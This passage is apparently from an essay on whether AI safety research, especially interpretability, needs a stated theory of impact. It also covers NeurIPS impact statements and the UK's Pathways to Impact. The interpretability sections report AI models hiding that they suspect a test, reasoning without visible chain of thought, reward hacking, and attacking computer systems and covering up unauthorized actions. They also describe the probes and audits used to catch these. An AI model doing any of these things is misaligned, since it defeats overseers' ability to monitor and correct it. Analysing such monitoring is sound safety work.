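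The behavioural test had failed, and a method that used the model's internals partly repaired it. This makes Hubinger's argument about evaluations look much stronger. A result of 0% would have been seriously misleading, although the 8% is still uncertain. Steering can have side effects, and it is hard to prove that a model misbehaved because it no longer suspected a test.

The same case supports Segerie on another point, because the successful method was so simple. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector, even though the field had put years of work into them. Nanda and colleagues had also expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In a talk the same month, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what a model is doing. When researchers already know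 which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods work better.

Whether Segerie was right therefore depends partly on what counts as interpretability. Simpler methods usually worked better than mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense, as he said, but Sonnet 4.5 is a clear counterexample if interpretability includes any use of a model's internals. Segerie had doubted in 2023 that steering vectors count as interpretability, and Nanda's team agreed that its new approach was broader than mechanistic interpretability.

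Chain-of-thought monitoring, the alternative Segerie preferred, has also become less reliable. In 2023 he thought it about 60% likely that models would have to do their dangerous reasoning in more or less readable English, where people could monitor it. The researcher who had proposed the idea gave it 20%. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had also found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Chain-of-thought monitoring may still be useful, but it is no longer a good reason to neglect methods that look inside the model.

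This was one of Lindsey's reasons for changing the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to fully understand neural networks. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Another reason was the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Shah had suggested using interpretability for this in 2023, when there were far fewer incidents to investigate.

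Segerie later decided he had basically been wrong to call public interpretability research too dangerous, since it had not significantly boosted capabilities. He didn't rule out that it might one day lead to a much more efficient way of training models. He still worried, with some reason, that it could create false confidence. After the publicity about sparse autoencoders, at least one policy memo dismissed AI safety concerns on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability had been solved.

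### Has interpretability changed a decision?

By 2026, developers were using interpretability in audits and monitoring. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One language model turns the audited model's internal activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In the audit, the tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

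This training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the turn to proxy tasks, objects that the tool may hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to reveal, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this by confirming their audit findings with independent methods. They also found that AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it.

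Simpler tools are already part of routine monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, as the first layer of its internal monitoring system. Other layers include a model that reviews behaviour and an agent that investigates it, and people can step in before an incident gets worse. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect, in real time, when a model is exploiting flaws in its task to get a high score. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding is consistent with OpenAI's use of probes.

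These are real uses, more than Segerie expected in 2023. They can change which test results a developer trusts and which incidents its staff investigate. But none of these accounts describes a developer delaying or withholding a model because of interpretability findings, and the theory of impact for auditing depends on that step.

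## Whether and when to require one

Segerie argued that particular theories of impact were wrong. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought people should not judge new scientific research by its theory of impact at all. If he is right, better theories would not help, and people should ask for something else.

### Uses nobody can foresee

Ngo argued that people can rarely picture what a breakthrough will make possible until it has happened. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo thought alignment researchers back-chain too much and forward-chain too little, while most machine-learning researchers do the opposite. Segerie often wrote that he didn't see how interpretability would help with some task, and Ngo answered that nobody can see how until someone invents the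 technique.

Segerie replied that this defence "proves too much", because it could be used to justify any line of research, however poor. He thought the only way to tell whether a direction is promising is to argue about its content and list the main difficulties.

The electricity example shows that research can be enormously useful without a theory of impact. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, since people remember electricity and forget the work that led nowhere. It also doesn't help anyone choose between two projects whose uses are equally unknown.

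But Segerie's reply doesn't show that arguments about content have to extend to existential risk. In the same discussion, another commenter suggested that mathematical theories of deep learning were a more direct route to understanding it than interpretability. Ngo disagreed, because he thought those theories did little to connect neural networks with the real world. He preferred interpretability's work on superposition and induction heads, which he considered more fundamental. Both argued about content without mentioning a catastrophe. So authors can reasonably be vague about the final use of early research, but they should still be able to explain why people will learn more from it than from the obvious alternatives.

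Ngo also complained that most research on coordination, which Segerie wanted more of, helps people do things now without helping them learn how to do things better in the long term. This suggests that the norm is biased toward work with an immediate use. A tidy theory of impact is easy to write for such work, so a funder who rewards tidiness will tend to fund shallow work. Segerie replied that he would happily put more into alignment research once people could be sure of avoiding catastrophes from misuse and gross negligence.

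Nanda said he largely agreed with the responses from Ngo and Rohin Shah. His own work includes a small example of an unplanned benefit. He told Filan that in his study of grokking he had tried hard to understand a finished network, and that an explanation of what happened during training then "just fell out".

His warnings about goal-directed basic science and fragile theories limit the norm less than they might seem to. He still ranked checking a particular system above general science, so he was willing to judge basic research by its likely effect on x-risk. His advice counts against requiring each author to commit to one chain of steps and follow it every week, but it is compatible with occasionally asking what the work might be for and accepting several tentative answers.

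### Indirect causes

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika object to tracing impact through a single causal chain. They argue that accidents in complex systems often have several causes that feed back on one another, whereas older methods of hazard analysis look for a root cause that sets off a sequence of events ending in failure. If researchers must link their work directly to one failure, they will leave out much of what affects a system's safety, such as a company's safety culture, the size of its safety team, or the pressure to release a product.

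Anomaly detection picks out unusual behaviour in a system. A better detector might reduce alarm fatigue, in which operators see so many warnings that they start to ignore them. It might also make inspections cheaper. Neither improvement would prevent a specific catastrophe, but both could make one less likely.

An indirect effect still needs an explanation, and their x-risk sheet includes a prompt for one. But almost any work might improve "culture" or "norms" somewhat. A commenter on Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), who had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, described this problem. He had chosen work that looked like a contribution to AI safety, with only a strained idea of how it would lead to safe AI. Most people he spoke to in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes, and many justified their work by its indirect benefits. He thought people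 should be very sceptical of a project whose direct effects are unpromising.

Thomas Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks, answered that people applied this suspicion too freely, because indirect effects are often very large. His example was a billionaire who was able to fund AI safety research because he had started a cryptocurrency exchange. He evidently meant Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed four months later. The example still shows that indirect effects can be large, but they can be harmful as well as good. An author who relies on them should at least say whose behaviour the work would change, and how anyone could tell.

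### Box ticking

Scholl's post was about a different danger, which he proposed calling "safetywashing". It is the AI alignment equivalent of greenwashing, in which companies misleadingly present themselves as good for the environment. His example was a company that wanted to train AI models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

Hendrycks commented that the x-risk sheet was meant to address this problem, since authors who fill it in have to explain their thinking and gather evidence that they are doing more than advancing capabilities. He linked to the then-new paper on forecasting world events as an example.

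A user called Bird Concept was unconvinced, because the sheet was reminiscent of the safety questionnaires that psychology students had to complete before running a study. Most students did what they had planned anyway and bent their answers to fit just before the deadline. Bird Concept quoted the forecasting paper's claim about helping political leaders, and said that most AI papers could find some connection to x-risk at that level of abstraction. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a platform where leading forecasters worked on questions about AI, and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. If sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to write about it anyway.

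Woodside agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but thought they would exploit social influence, blog posts and vagueness much more. Without the sheet, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their paper helped with safety, changing the story for each listener, and the critic would have had nothing in writing to attack. A standard form also stops researchers from discussing only the points that suit them. Researchers whose work mainly advances capabilities must either admit it or write down a contorted argument that others can refute. He added that no sheet could protect a funder who only checked whether the boxes were ticked.

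He seems right that a written answer is easier to criticise, and the critic's use of the quotation is an example. But some written answers are too vague to refute. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would show better forecasts had failed to help political leaders with AI. Woodside himself would have been "a bit worried" to see sheets at every conference. He preferred to require them only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek AI safety funding, because their authors are already talking about safety.

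### What happened at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS tried something close to the universal rule that worried Woodside. It required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% had effectively opted out of writing a statement, with rates from 25% for theory papers to 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable". In a survey of authors that the paper cites, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

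Authors also used more positive words than negative ones, though this is only a crude measure of what they were willing to admit. Ashurst and colleagues blame much of the problem on incentives, since NeurIPS set no standard of quality and gave authors little reason to do more than the minimum. The official guidance was also limited, and some authors may have thought they were supposed to advertise benefits, as they do in grant applications.

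Some authors took the task seriously. The GPT-3 paper had a 4,337-word statement, and several people contributed mainly by analysing its ethical implications. Three-quarters of theory papers included some discussion even though their authors could have opted out. Ashurst and colleagues thought one year with so little guidance was too short a trial to judge the idea.

NeurIPS used its separate impact statement for only one year. According to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The organisers replaced the statement with a checklist that included a question about whether the authors had discussed potential negative impacts. Authors could answer no, and any discussion had to fit within the page limit, which was made slightly longer.

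*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found impact statements in only 32.9% of the 2021 papers. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had to search for phrases such as "societal impact" instead of checking a set section. Still, most authors probably wrote their 2020 statements only because they had to. Of the 231 statements from 2021 that the researchers read closely, 11% proposed a way to reduce harm and about 2% described one already put into practice.

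Recent papers show that a requirement can achieve very little once it becomes routine. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, also made impact statements compulsory, as Jessica Hullman noted in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). Authors with nothing particular to discuss may copy a sentence from ICML's template saying that there are many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". *Tool-Genesis* (2026) printed the template's instructions, including that sentence, under the impact statement heading instead of a statement of its own.

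*ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on peer review with language models, did include the current NeurIPS checklist. It reports no negative societal impacts under one item, then names two under the next, citation farming and over-reliance on automated scores. Two papers are a small sample, but reviewers who read the answers could have asked for an easy correction.

### Pathways to Impact

British researchers faced a similar demand with more at stake. In 2009 the UK research councils introduced "Pathways to Impact", a two-page plan for engaging with people outside academia who might use the research. Applicants also summarised who would benefit and how (University of Manchester, *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*). From April 2015, the councils made an acceptable plan a condition of funding (Bournemouth University, *RCUK pathways to impact*, 2015).

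Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics in the UK and Australia about such statements for *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017), and summarised the results in *Impact sensationalism* (2016). Interviewees described impact projections as "virtually meaningless" and "made up stories", and those in theoretical fields were especially troubled. "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies," said one British professor. Fifty interviews can't show how common such exaggeration was. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said that a few proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could tell what was plausible.

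In *Pathways to excellence in public engagement*, Holliman (2018) described a review he led for the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), one of the research councils, which found that reviewers assessed the plans inconsistently and sometimes without rigour. Researchers were unsure whether they needed a good plan to get funding. Applicants rarely asked for money to carry out the plans, because panels gave priority to what they considered real research. Holliman thought each of these faults could be fixed.

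The councils dropped both documents in March 2020. The UK government's *Boost for UK science with unlimited visa offer* (2020) called them an "unnecessary requirement to precisely forecast the long-term benefits" of unpredictable projects. But the councils had never officially asked for such forecasts. Bournemouth University's *Why do I need to think about the impact of my research?* told applicants that funders were not asking them to predict actual outcomes, and that anyone who saw no route to impact could use the form to explain why. Applicants competing for money apparently thought they had to give a forecast anyway. According to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*, the reason given by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the councils' parent body, was that the documents had provided little benefit when it made funding decisions.

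Funders still considered impact after they dropped the form. The University of Cambridge (2020) told its researchers to discuss it in the main case for their project instead, and by the end of 2021 impact was a primary criterion for every STFC grant (STFC, 2021).

### Whom to ask, and when

None of these studies measured whether the rules led anyone to choose better projects, and none concerned existential risk. The advice below is an inference from these studies and the arguments above.

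NeurIPS and the research councils asked everyone about impact, including people who had never claimed their work would benefit society. An alignment researcher who says a paper reduces x-risk has already raised the subject, so it is fair to ask how it does so. This favours Woodside's narrower rule. It also favours letting authors say "I don't know yet" without penalty. NeurIPS authors who wrote "not applicable" lost little, whereas British applicants could lose a grant, and some of them made things up.

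NeurIPS authors usually wrote their impact statements after finishing the research, too late to affect what they worked on. British applicants wrote theirs while they could still change the project, but that was also when they knew least about how it would turn out. A mentor can avoid much of this problem by asking for a theory of impact before the project starts and again once there are results. A conversation works well at the early stage because the student can give a bad answer, hear why it is bad and change the plan, without anyone having to polish a form. The mentor should also ask what project the student would do instead.

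Funders have to compare applicants, so they need something in writing. Before asking, they should decide how a weak answer will affect an application and who will read it critically, both of which were unclear in STFC's system. They could also keep a separate budget for basic research, so that its applicants don't have to invent uses to compete with applied projects. UKRI now does something like this, separating curiosity-driven research from government priorities and support for companies in its 2026–27 budget.

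Reviewers see a paper after the research is done, so they can usefully fix only its claims. If the authors write that a method will help against deceptive alignment, the reviewer can ask them to supply the missing step in the argument or remove the sentence. Rejecting a sound paper for making no safety claim would mostly teach authors to add one.

How specific the answer should be depends on the work. Someone building a monitoring tool should be able to name its likely users, the systems it would run on and the cheaper method it has to beat. For an evaluation, such as a test of whether a model deceives its developers, the author should above all say who would act on the result, and roughly what result would make them delay a release or change the training.

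Basic research needs a looser standard. The author should be able to say what question the work would answer, why this approach is likely to teach more than the alternatives, and what finding would make them stop. One or two possible uses are welcome, but demanding every step from the work to a lower risk of catastrophe would be a mistake. Since anyone can call a project basic to escape the harder questions, the mentor or funder should also agree with the author on a date to ask them again. By then the author should be able to name something other researchers can do or explain because of the work.
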